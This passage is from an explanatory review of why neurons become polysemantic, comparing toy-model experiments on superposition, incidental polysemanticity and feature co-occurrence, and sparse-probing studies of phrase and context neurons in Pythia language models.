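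| 0.003 | 0.3 | Polysemantic neurons carry more features |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | All highly polysemantic |

At intermediate densities, the most important features tended to have their own neurons, while less important features shared neurons in the same layer. Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for secondary ones. Nearly all the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly contained its primary feature, and the secondary features became visible only at lower activations. Examining only the strongest activations would therefore miss much of the sharing.

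One of these networks shows how rare co-occurrence makes a shared neuron useful. In simplified form, the neuron computes

ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂),

so it is active when x₁ is positive and also when x₂ is negative. The next layer multiplies its activation by ½ to estimate |x₁| and by 2 to estimate |x₂|. If only x₂ is active, with a value of −1, the neuron's activation is ½. The estimate of |x₂| is then correctly 1, and the estimate of |x₁| is ¼ instead of 0. If only x₁ is active, with a value of 1, the activation is 2 and the estimate of |x₁| is correct, but |x₂| comes out as 4 instead of 0.

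To prevent this large error, another neuron responds to positive x₁ and subtracts a large amount from the estimate of |x₂|. The final ReLU turns the negative result into 0. The network then gives an acceptable answer when either feature is active alone, and the subtraction mainly causes errors when both are active. The neuron that responds to both of these unrelated features is polysemantic in the usual sense, and sharing it adds little error overall because few inputs contain both features.

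The experiment supports the idea that neurons become polysemantic when features are rarely active together. But lowering the density makes each feature rarer and also reduces co-occurrence, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Since all features are independent, it also doesn't test whether features are more likely to share a neuron if they occur together less often than other features do. The result doesn't show that having too few neurons is the only cause of polysemanticity, because toy networks can also develop polysemantic neurons when they have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

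### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues used correlations from real text instead of designing them. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each feature is 1 if its word occurs in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and 0 otherwise. This format, called a bag of words, omits word order and word counts. The resulting dataset has 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples.

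Their main network was the ReLU-output model, trained to reconstruct the list of words in each block. For comparison, they trained a linear version without the ReLU. They varied the number of dimensions and trained some networks with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

In the simplest case of helpful interference, described earlier, a network stores the sum of two features that always occur together and estimates each one as half of that sum. Half of each estimate comes from the feature itself and the other half is interference from the other feature. Without the interference, the network would need larger weights to produce the same estimates.

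The same thing can happen with many features. Suppose that n features vary along only m independent directions, as when a few topics determine which words appear. A linear network with m dimensions can then reconstruct all of them perfectly. Measured from the features' averages, the interference in the reading of feature i is always

(1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ.

The interference is proportional to the feature itself, so it makes up exactly the part of the reading that the feature's own weight leaves out. Real text fits this description only approximately, so the interference also contains an error. A ReLU with a negative constant can remove some of the resulting false readings.

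Prieto and colleagues tested the effect of the number of dimensions with 12 artificial on/off features that behave like the months of the year. For each sample, they chose a point on a circle and made features near that point more likely to be active, so January often occurred with February and seldom with July. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as the linear network did, so features that often occurred together had similar directions. With six to ten dimensions, it instead arranged them in pairs of opposite directions, which requires at least six dimensions for 12 features. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension. The data were the same throughout, so the number of dimensions alone determined whether co-occurring features overlapped.

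The networks trained on Wikipedia also placed related words close together. With 200 dimensions, words formed distinct groups, such as verbs, names and sports terms. The groups were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared with weight decay. The evidence is from two-dimensional maps of the word directions, which show the trend but don't measure it exactly.

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions of the 12 months formed a circle when projected onto the plane in which they varied most. No two were perpendicular, but a linear decoder could still explain 98% of the months' variance. The direction for "Christmas" pointed towards the months it occurs with, so "December" strengthened the signal for "Christmas". If all 12 months appeared in a block of text, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled, which prevented a false positive.

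Prieto and colleagues then compared how well the network reconstructed a word alone and in its normal context. If interference only did harm, the network should reconstruct a word best when it appears alone. But context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", 81% of those containing "Christmas", and all of those containing "mbar", a unit of air pressure. When "Christmas" appeared alone, its reconstructed value was only about 0.2.

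Some of this help is closer to guessing the word than to storing it. On ordinary text, the network explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" by inferring the word from others that usually appear with it, such as the band members' surnames. It explained almost none when "Beatles" appeared alone. Even words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance formed meaningful groups. The network had learned their topic but not how to tell them apart, so similar directions can be a sign of partial merging. Sparse autoencoders can also merge features that often occur together.

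Helpful interference also did not fully explain how the network recovered most words. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed the ReLU. Passing the linear test does not show that other words helped, because a frequent word with a direction almost to itself would also pass, and 800 dimensions could hold a few hundred such words.

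### When the simple prediction reverses

In these experiments, features that often occur together can end up with overlapping directions, the opposite of the simple prediction. Whether this happens depends on several conditions.

If a few patterns account for most of the variation in the data, a network with few dimensions does best to store those patterns, which favours overlap between features that occur together. With more dimensions, it can represent features individually, in perpendicular or opposite directions. This change happens at different widths for different features. In the Wikipedia networks, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular at a width where those for the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped, in numerical order.

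Weight decay also favors sharing, because sharing needs smaller weights. A network that uses the ReLU to filter interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If the network instead projects the data onto m main patterns, they add up to m. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200.

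This can make a network merge features even when it has space for both. Take two on/off features that each occur at rate p and occur together at rate q. Separate dimensions give no error and squared weights of 2. Storing the features with equal weights of 1/√2 gives an error of p − q and squared weights of 1. If weight decay adds λ to the loss for each unit of squared weight, merging is the better of these two solutions when

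p − q < λ.

At p = 0.01, two features that occur together 95% of the time merge if the penalty λ is above 0.0005, while independent features merge only if λ is almost 20 times as large.

Merging features is also less harmful when they are only present or absent, like the words in a bag of words, than when their strengths vary, as in the 2022 experiments. Prieto and colleagues add that the differences between paired features accounted for too much of the variance in the earlier data. Discarding those differences made the paired features indistinguishable. In text, a few dimensions can capture much of the variation while leaving words close together but distinct.

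When the text blocks are longer, they contain more words but fewer independent patterns, and linear decoders recover more of what the network has learned. Words in the same block count as occurring together even if they are several sentences apart, so the result is most relevant to features that persist over a passage, such as its topic. Prieto and colleagues also found similar groups and a circle of months in a small transformer, but they had trained it to list all the words that had appeared so far, which is again a bag-of-words task.

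Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Spectral Superposition*. Unrelated features that seldom occur together can reuse dimensions to save space. Related features, such as the days of the week, may share dimensions because their arrangement represents how they are related. Such an arrangement doesn't require co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another. The cities' coordinates could be read from its representations, although no two cities were correlated in the data.

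The older result still holds under some conditions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in a sparse input. The evidence had to pass through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. When two classes always received evidence together, their directions became perpendicular, while the other angles varied between training runs.

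The same researchers found a different pattern in image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. There, the direction for "cat" was closer to the direction for "dog" than to those for less similar classes. Because each training picture has only one label, the 2022 experiments would suggest opposite directions for "cat" and "dog". But cats and dogs share visual properties, such as fur and pointed ears, that are evidence for both labels. Whether the two count as mutually exclusive therefore depends on whether we consider the labels or the evidence for them.

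None of these results directly shows which features would share a neuron. The Wikipedia networks and the main networks Stevinson and colleagues used to study correlations have no ReLU on their compressed layer, so those findings concern directions rather than neurons. The same is true of the correlation experiments of Elhage and colleagues. The absolute-value networks do have neurons, but their features are independent.

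Adding a ReLU to the toy models' compressed layer without retraining would make sharing between co-occurring features easier to see than sharing between exclusive ones, because features with opposite weights cannot both activate a neuron. A network trained with that ReLU might arrange features differently, perhaps by giving exclusive features both positive weights and using a negative bias to remove false readings. An experimenter could test this by training the absolute-value model on correlated and anticorrelated features, holding each feature's frequency fixed, and counting which pairs come to activate the same neurons.

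## The rival account: polysemantic neurons by accident of training

Polysemantic neurons can also form in a network that has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that random initial weights can connect two unrelated features to the same neuron by chance, and training can then strengthen both connections. They call this incidental polysemanticity. This explanation is the main rival to the capacity account, the view that neurons are polysemantic because a network has more useful features than neurons. Both causes could operate in the same network.

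In this account, chance collisions between features are harmless only under certain conditions, one of which concerns how often the features occur together. Apart from that condition, there seems to be no reason for features that share a neuron to occur together less often than others, because chance decides which features share one.

### A network with room for every feature

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a post that gives a preliminary report on the work, describes an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The network resembles the ReLU-output model of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many hidden neurons (m) as there are features (n). It has no bias terms, and every training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

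When feature i is present, the hidden activations are its direction wᵢ, and the network's output for feature j is ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ). Reconstruction is perfect if every direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive inner product. Giving each feature its own neuron meets both conditions. So does having two features share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1, as in the earlier example of storing x₁ − x₂. Each feature has a single weight of size 1 in both cases, so the penalty is the same and sharing doesn't change the loss.

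The hidden layer has no nonlinear function, so only the L1 penalty gives it a privileged basis. The penalty is λ for a feature in the direction (1, 0) and 1.41λ for one in the direction (0.71, 0.71).

The full loss is

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ| ],

where j runs over the other features and wᵢₖ is the weight of feature i on neuron k. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Apart from constant factors, it changes wᵢ at the rate

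(1 − |wᵢ|²) wᵢ − Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ) wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ).

Lecomte and colleagues describe the three terms as forces:

- Feature benefit lengthens a direction until its length is 1.
- Interference pushes apart directions that have a positive inner product.
- Regularization pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength, λ.

### Why the largest weight wins

Feature benefit increases a weight in proportion to its size, while regularization shrinks large and small weights equally fast. Leaving interference aside, the size of a weight grows at the rate

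(1 − |wᵢ|²) |wᵢₖ| − λ,

which is positive only if the weight is larger than λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²).

Suppose a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three neurons, and λ is 0.115. The squared weights sum to 0.77, so the threshold is 0.115/(1 − 0.77) = 0.5. The 0.6 weight grows, the 0.5 weight stays the same, and the 0.4 weight shrinks. As the smallest weight disappears, the length of the weight vector approaches 1 and the threshold rises. The middle weight then falls below the threshold and shrinks, until only the largest weight remains.

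The gaps between the weights widen throughout this process, so a feature usually ends up on the neuron it was most strongly connected to at the start. Lecomte and colleagues calculated that, without interference, the number of neurons a feature uses falls as 1/(λt)², where t is the training time. It reaches one when t is about 1/λ.

### When two features land on the same neuron

Interference is weak at first, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. It becomes important later, when two features have lost most of their weights but both still have a large one on the same neuron. What happens next depends on the signs of those weights:

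- In a malign collision, the two weights have the same sign. Each feature causes a false reading of the other, so interference shrinks both weights. One or both quickly fall to zero, and another neuron has to take over.
- In a benign collision, the weights have opposite signs. The ReLU removes the false readings, so nothing separates the two features. Both weights grow, and the neuron becomes polysemantic.

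Any two features have a probability of 1/m of having their largest initial weights on the same neuron, and half of these collisions are benign. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of benign collisions is

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m.

For 256 features, the estimate gives the following numbers of neurons:

| Neurons in total | With two features | With one feature | With none |
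|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 224 | 784 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 248 | 3,844 |

In the narrowest network, half of the features share a neuron even though 64 neurons are left over.

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, and the predicted factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. At the end of training, all weights were 0 or close to ±1.

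At 256 neurons, three or more features often start on the same neuron and some have to move, which could make the estimate wrong. A second count that allows for this movement gives almost the same answer. Each neuron has two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight. If 256 features end up in 256 of the 512 places at random, about 64 neurons will have both places filled.

Adding neurons removes this kind of polysemanticity only slowly. On the capacity account, 256 neurons are enough for 256 features. On the accidental account, a layer with n features needs about n²/4 neurons before the expected number of polysemantic neurons falls to one. That is about 16,000 neurons for 256 features and 25 million for 10,000.

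Lecomte and colleagues suggest changing the training instead. One could duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and continue training in the hope that each copy keeps one of the features.

### Noise instead of a penalty

Few networks are trained with an L1 penalty on their activations, but Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity.

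Only some kinds of noise favour single neurons over mixed directions. Suppose noise either adds σ to each neuron's activation or subtracts σ from it, independently of the other neurons. The reading of a feature with the direction (1, 0) is always off by σ. With the direction (0.71, 0.71), it is off by 1.41σ half of the time and correct otherwise. The average squared error is the same for both directions. But if another feature has already lowered the reading to −σ, only the mixed direction's error of 1.41σ is large enough to make it positive. Gaussian noise of equal strength at every neuron would not favour single neurons, because it has the same distribution in every direction.

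Noise can even make sharing beneficial. If feature i is active and feature j has its own neuron, this noise produces a false reading of j half of the time. If j shares i's neuron with a weight of −1, j's reading is close to −1 and the ReLU removes the noise. Putting features that never occur together on the same neuron could therefore help a network even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

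### The missing co-occurrence

One reader of the post objected that the result probably depends heavily on the training data. Each input contains a single feature, so two features with opposite weights on the same neuron never cancel. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features were active independently and not too rarely, and would perhaps disappear after enough training.

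The researchers replied that the result does depend on this assumption, but that the assumption is fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They expected the largest weight to win most of the time anyway, and thought the question worth testing.

The direct test would be to train the same model on data in which features co-occur at different rates. Shi and colleagues discuss incidental polysemanticity in their 2026 survey but mention no such experiment. They write that the mechanism has been established in stylized settings and observed in trained models.

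A rough calculation suggests that co-occurrence would break up some benign collisions and leave others in place. Suppose features i and j share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1, and feature j gains a small weight ε on an unused neuron while its direction keeps a length of 1. On inputs with both features, the squared error falls from 2 to 2(1 − ε²). If a fraction r of the inputs with feature j also contain feature i, this pushes the new weight up with a strength of 4rε. The penalty pushes it down with a strength of λ. The weight therefore grows only if

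ε > λ/(4r).

With λ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0125 if the features occur together in 20% of the inputs that contain feature j, and 0.25 if they occur together in 1%. Weights in a network with 256 neurons start at about 0.06, which is between these two thresholds. Features that often occur together should therefore separate easily, while features that rarely do could remain on the same neuron, even though separate neurons would give a lower loss.

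### How chance could produce the predicted pattern

If features come to share neurons by chance and training then separates the pairs that often co-occur, the pairs that still share a neuron will have lower lift than pairs that don't. The comparative version of the prediction would therefore hold even without a shortage of neurons.

Suppose one in 20 pairs of features often occurs together. Of 64 benign collisions, about three would involve such a pair. If interference separates them, a survey of the trained network will find none. We would expect the same result under the capacity account. Finding none would also be weak evidence of any selection, since 64 random pairs have a 4% chance of including none that often occur together.

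Low lift could therefore show that interference influenced which features share a neuron, but not that a shortage of neurons forced them to share. Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether the two kinds of polysemanticity can be told apart from the trained network alone or only by knowing what happened during training. Varying the network's width and random seed may be more informative, because chance collisions should persist in networks with well over one neuron per feature and should involve different features in each training run.

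The published experiments cannot show whether this selection takes place, because every pair of features in them has a lift of 0, including the pairs that share a neuron and those that don't.

The shared neurons also differ from those usually called polysemantic, such as the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, which activates positively for both features. Because the hidden layer in this model is linear, a shared neuron activates positively for one feature and negatively for the other. If two features both have positive weights on the same neuron, they form a malign collision, which training removes.

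Lecomte and colleagues suggest that a collision could also be harmless if the two features never occur in the same context, because later layers can use the context to tell them apart. For example, a neuron could respond to both a German word and a programming keyword, while other neurons indicate whether the text is German or code. Both features could then have positive weights, as in familiar polysemantic neurons. But since such collisions are harmless only when the features occur in different contexts, the ones that survive training would again combine features that rarely occur together.

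### Different solutions with the same loss

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without chance collisions in a layer that has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Several solutions may have the same loss, and training may reach one with many polysemantic neurons.

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks to recover 512 features that a fixed random matrix had compressed into 64 numbers. The networks in their main comparison had 1,024 ReLU neurons. Each feature was independently active with probability 1/64, so an input had eight active features on average.

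Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, reached the same loss but had very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. A neuron counted as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response to single features. The monosemantic neurons had negative constants, which help remove interference. When Jermyn and colleagues started the constants at about −1 instead of 0, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested and had slightly lower loss.

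Features in these networks did occur together, unlike those in the experiments of Lecomte and colleagues, yet polysemantic neurons remained long after the loss had stopped falling. Co-occurrence therefore does not always remove polysemanticity when neurons outnumber features. However, this is not quite the test the reader proposed, because the task and architecture are different.

Most of the polysemantic neurons also responded to most features, not just two or three, so they can hardly be a way of separating features that often occur together. Any two features were active together in only one out of 4,096 inputs, but a neuron that responds to half of the features would have at least two of them active in about 91% of inputs. Someone who looked only at pairs would conclude that the neuron's features rarely co-occur, even though some of them interfere on most inputs. All pairs in this experiment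 have a lift of 1, so the experiment doesn't support the comparative version.

The network was still short of input dimensions, with only 64 for 512 features. Even the most monosemantic networks had about 64 neurons that responded to many features, and these mainly adjusted the confidence of the network's output. The compressed input may explain these neurons, but it can't explain why some networks had many more polysemantic neurons than others.

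In a second task, computing absolute values, the solutions with more monosemantic neurons had a lower loss. Training can evidently produce a polysemantic solution even when a better one with more monosemantic neurons exists.

### More ways to overlap than to stay apart

Adler and colleagues propose a reason training might produce polysemantic solutions more often than monosemantic ones. One of their networks had 16 on/off inputs and 16 hidden neurons. The inputs formed eight pairs, and the network had to detect whether both members of at least one pair were on. One neuron per pair would have been enough, but the trained network used a group of several neurons for each pair, and many of these groups shared neurons. One neuron responded to four of the eight pairs.

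With 16 neurons, there are about 519 million ways to give each of the eight pairs its own neuron. If each pair can instead use any four neurons, it has 1,820 options, and the eight pairs together have about 10²⁶. Many of these combinations overlap too much to work, but the workable ones could still greatly outnumber the monosemantic assignments. Adler and colleagues suspect that gradient descent therefore tends to reach an overlapping solution first and cannot leave it. They compare this hypothesis to the findings of Lecomte and colleagues.

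The inputs often occurred together in this experiment, because between two and six of them were on in every training example. This caused interference when one input from each of two different pairs was on, because neurons that served both pairs then gave a false signal. The network kept these errors small by limiting the overlap between any two codes and by using other neurons as evidence against a positive answer. Features that occur together can therefore share a neuron if the rest of the layer can correct the errors.

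The experiment did not test whether co-occurrence affects which features share a neuron, because the data were random and no pair of features was more likely to be active together than any other. If only the number of available solutions mattered, features that share a neuron should have about the same lift as those that don't. If overlap between features that often occur together caused too many errors, features that share a neuron would have lower lift.

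### Spreading features for safety

Polysemanticity may also protect a network against damage. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) summarizes an argument by Marshall and Kirchner (2024) that polysemantic codes allow redundancy. When each feature is spread over many neurons, disturbing one neuron does less harm. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, should encourage such codes.

For example, two features in a layer of four neurons could have the directions (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). If one neuron fails, the reading of an active feature falls from 1 to ¾, whereas it would fall to 0 if the feature had its own neuron and that neuron failed. All four neurons are polysemantic, but the features don't interfere while every neuron works, because their directions are perpendicular. When one neuron fails, each active feature changes the reading of the other by ¼.

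Co-occurrence therefore hardly matters in such a code, and redundancy by itself gives little reason to expect low lift.

Random disturbances have opposite effects in the two accounts. In Lecomte and colleagues' work, noise can help concentrate each feature on a single neuron, while in the other account redundancy is a reason to spread a feature across several. The kind of disturbance probably matters, because a small error in every neuron is a different problem from the loss of a whole neuron.

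### Features learned because they are present together

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, describe a process that combines features because they occur together. They studied networks that sort inputs into two classes. Core features determine the class, while background features are independent of it. All feature directions in the input are perpendicular, and the networks have enough neurons.

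Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and half of the pictures of each animal contain grass. By chance, one neuron comes to respond to 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels, and its output counts as evidence for a cow. Because it is a ReLU neuron, a picture changes its weights only if the picture activates it. With equal numbers of both animals, cows on grass strengthen the neuron's weight for grass in 22.5% of all pictures, while camels on grass weaken it in only 2.5%. The neuron therefore learns to respond to grass as well as cows, although grass doesn't help tell the animals apart. In a linear neuron, every picture would change the weights, so the two effects would cancel.

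Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens in a two-layer ReLU network, even with weight decay, but not in the corresponding linear network. They also looked for it in a deep network by adding red borders to the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The red was unrelated to the labels, but visualizations of the network's learned features had visibly different colours.

Feature contamination implies nearly the opposite about co-occurrence. The neuron gains weight for grass only because grass is present in pictures that activate it. It would gain no weight this way for a feature that never appeared with cows, however many spare neurons there were. The features have to be active together reasonably often, though they don't have to be correlated. The theory of Zhang and colleagues assumes that all features are present to some degree in almost every input, so the effect may be much weaker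 for very sparse features.

The merging of concepts in sparse autoencoders, described earlier, doesn't require correlation either. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, the merging depends on the concepts often occurring together.

Several of these processes could shape neurons in the same trained network. Interference would tend to separate features that often occur together, and contamination would tend to combine them. If both effects were common, the average lift of features that share a neuron could be close to 1 even though co-occurrence strongly influenced individual neurons.

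## Sparse probing of language models

Researchers choose the features in a toy model and know which inputs contain them, but in a language model they first have to find out which neurons respond to which features. One method is sparse probing, which tests how well the activations of a few neurons predict a feature that researchers have labelled in advance.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for over 100 features in seven Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. The features included parts of speech, natural and programming languages, two-word phrases, and facts about people, such as occupation. For the phrases, they found what they believe is the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. Part of their explanation is that these phrases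 can never occur together.

### How a sparse probe works

To train a sparse probe, researchers run text labelled for a feature through the model and record the activations of one layer's neurons. They pick k of these neurons and fit a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of their activations, plus a constant, into a probability that the feature is present. They then test the probe on text they did not use for training.

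Two numbers describe the result. Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the probe finds. Suppose a test set has 2,000 examples with a feature and 8,000 without it. If the probe gives 2,500 positive answers and 1,900 are correct, its precision is 76% and its recall is 95%. The F1 score combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

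which is 0.84 in this example.

Picking the neurons is difficult because there are so many combinations. A layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which form about 1.4 billion sets of three. But choosing the neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the feature worked almost as well as much slower methods. In the best layer, one neuron chosen this way gave an average F1 score of 0.83, and eight gave 0.89. Randomly chosen neurons gave 0.57 for one and 0.76 for eight, so a good score from several neurons is weak evidence that the network represents the feature in those neurons.

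When a probe uses a single neuron (k = 1), its precision and recall help indicate what that neuron responds to. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower feature than the one the researchers labelled. If recall is high but precision is low, the neuron may represent a broader feature or be polysemantic, and the scores alone can't show which. For example, one neuron in the largest model fired for every passive verb, but also for neighbouring prepositions and some other participles.

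Sparse probing results also depend on the negative examples, meaning those without the feature. If researchers look for a "politician" neuron and use random words as negative examples, they may find a neuron that responds to people in general. If they use only the names of other people, they may find one that responds to anything political.

### Neurons that seem to detect one phrase

Pythia models process "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase means something quite different from its parts. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 such compounds, including "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "living room". For each compound, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with its second word after a different word. The probe used the activations at the last token.

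For each compound, they found many individual neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. When they recorded these neurons' activations on a much wider range of text, the neurons also fired for many different, unrelated n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens). A neuron in an early layer of the smallest model fired for "prime factors" but also for "International Coven". In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations occurred within German words that begin with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have mistaken it for a detector of a German word.

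The probes did not detect this because every negative example shared a word with the compound, so a neuron could respond to any number of phrases without those words and lose no precision on the test. If a phrase ends at one in 100,000 tokens and its neuron also fires at one in 1,000 other tokens, about 1% of the neuron's activations are due to the phrase.

Three neurons together identified "social security" reliably, though none did alone. All three fired for the phrase and mostly stayed inactive when only one of its words was present. Each also fired for other inputs, sometimes more strongly than for the phrase. But when Gurnee and colleagues added the three activations, the total was almost always higher for "social security" than for any other combination of tokens they observed.

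A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security". The first also has an activation of 2 for phrase P, the second for phrase Q, and the third for phrase R. The total is 3 for "social security" and 2 for each of the other phrases, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. But if P and Q occurred at the same token, the total would be 4 and the network would wrongly detect "social security".

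Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the three neurons look polysemantic only because the features are rotated away from the neuron axes. They compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best of a set of random directions. The neurons predicted the compounds better, so the axes matter. Usually one to five neurons stood out, with many others somewhat less accurate, much like the primary and secondary features in the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues.

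Superposition also requires more features than neurons, but 21 compounds are far fewer than the neurons in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues consider it obvious that features outnumber neurons, because text contains so many phrases, names and facts. They suggest that GPT-3, which has about five million neurons, has probably learned of more people than that. This is plausible, but it infers the number of features from what a model must have learned instead of counting them. Shi and colleagues point out that Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show in the probing study that there were more features than neurons.

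### Why phrases are suited to sharing

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams, or n-grams of two tokens, but exactly one of them ends at any given token, so bigrams are mutually exclusive. The same is true of n-grams of any other fixed length.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the benefit by distinguishing two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, only one of two features is present, and the network must avoid detecting the other. A threshold can usually prevent a false detection because the absent feature gets a weaker signal. In simultaneous interference, both features are present, and the network must detect both without treating either as twice as strong. This is harder because the network must give the same reading for the first feature whether its signal is medium or high, while still rejecting the weak signal from the second feature alone.

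Independent features must be rare for simultaneous interference to be negligible (as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension), but mutually exclusive features never cause it, however common they are.

Without simultaneous interference, a network could in principle store any number of features in two dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues place n feature directions at equal distances around a circle. If the directions have length α and the constant in each feature's ReLU reading is b, recovery is perfect when

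α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −α² cos(2π/n).

The feature that is present then has a reading of 1, its two neighbours have readings of exactly 0, and the ReLU sets the rest to 0. For five features, this requires a length of 1.2 and a constant of −0.45. For a hundred, the values are about 22.5 and −506, so even a small relative error in the stored activations could cause a feature to be mistaken for its neighbour.

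N-grams have two other properties that make it easier for them to share neurons. They are either present or absent, with no intermediate strengths, and a neuron can detect them sharply by combining the current token with information about the previous one. So exclusivity is only one of several reasons the early layers might use shared neurons for phrases.

### Why n-grams cannot test the prediction

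N-grams are mutually exclusive by definition, so their exclusivity tells us nothing about the network. If we assigned 50 bigrams to neurons at random, every pair would have a lift of 0, whether or not the two bigrams shared a neuron. Such features therefore always satisfy the weak version of the prediction, but they can't support the comparative version, because pairs on the same neuron have the same lift as pairs on different neurons.

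Gurnee and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons can carry phrases in a usable form, but not that training groups phrases non-randomly. They did not compare the phrases that share a neuron with phrases grouped by chance, though this comparison would have been pointless for bigrams at the same token.

The phrases look unrelated partly because of how the neurons were selected. "Social security" and "social media" were both among the 21 compounds. A neuron that responded to both would have done poorly in the search for "social security" neurons, because other phrases beginning with "social" served as negative examples. The phrases that activate a selected neuron are therefore bound to look less related than they would without this filter.

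Comparing n-grams of different lengths would be more informative, because they can end at the same token, as "the social security" and "social security" do. Researchers could also test whether phrases that share a neuron tend to come from different kinds of text. Like Lecomte and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a neuron could combine features from different contexts, such as Python code and romance novels. If real networks do this, phrases that share a neuron should appear in the same documents less often than random pairs of equally common phrases do. This test could contradict the prediction, unlike a test of whether different n-grams of the same length end at the same token, which they never can.

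### Context neurons

Other features seemed to have neurons of their own. To find neurons that respond to a particular kind of text, such as French, Go code or patent documents, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over a whole passage. They found these context neurons mainly in the middle layers. One neuron in a model with a billion parameters fired at the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word.

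They also set individual context neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. In the smallest model, removing one French neuron increased the loss on French text by an average of 8%, with little effect on other text. In the largest model, removing one French neuron increased the loss on French text by only 0.2%, perhaps because that neuron plays a minor role or because other neurons largely duplicate what it does.

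Gurnee and colleagues suggest that context features are important enough to justify a dedicated neuron. Knowing that a text is in French helps predict nearly every word in it. Context may also be harder to represent in shared neurons, because the evidence for a language builds up gradually, without a sharp boundary between present and absent. They add that contexts may or may not be mutually exclusive.

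The contexts in these experiments, however, are mostly mutually exclusive. A passage is rarely both French prose and Go code, so features for the two should be very well suited to sharing a neuron. If they have separate neurons, low co-occurrence isn't enough to make features share one. This fits the analysis by Scherlis and colleagues, in which the most important features get a full dimension each. But contexts are also more common and less clear-cut than phrases, so comparing phrase neurons with context neurons cannot isolate the effect of co-occurrence.

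It is also difficult to show that a context neuron responds to nothing else. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens has a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of one million. Gurnee and colleagues found a related problem with a neuron that seemed to detect research paper titles. It had an F1 score above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations on the full data. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

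They note that even an important feature may share its neuron with a rare feature that tends not to occur with it. A French neuron that also responds to an obscure English phrase would fit the superposition hypothesis very well, but a sampling test would probably classify it as monosemantic.

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studied how later neurons use such a context. In the smallest Pythia model, a German neuron distinguished German from English with an F1 score of 0.97. Some later neurons recognize common German n-grams and predict how they continue, but only if the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues speculate that this reduces interference, because English text can no longer trigger the German n-gram predictions by accident.

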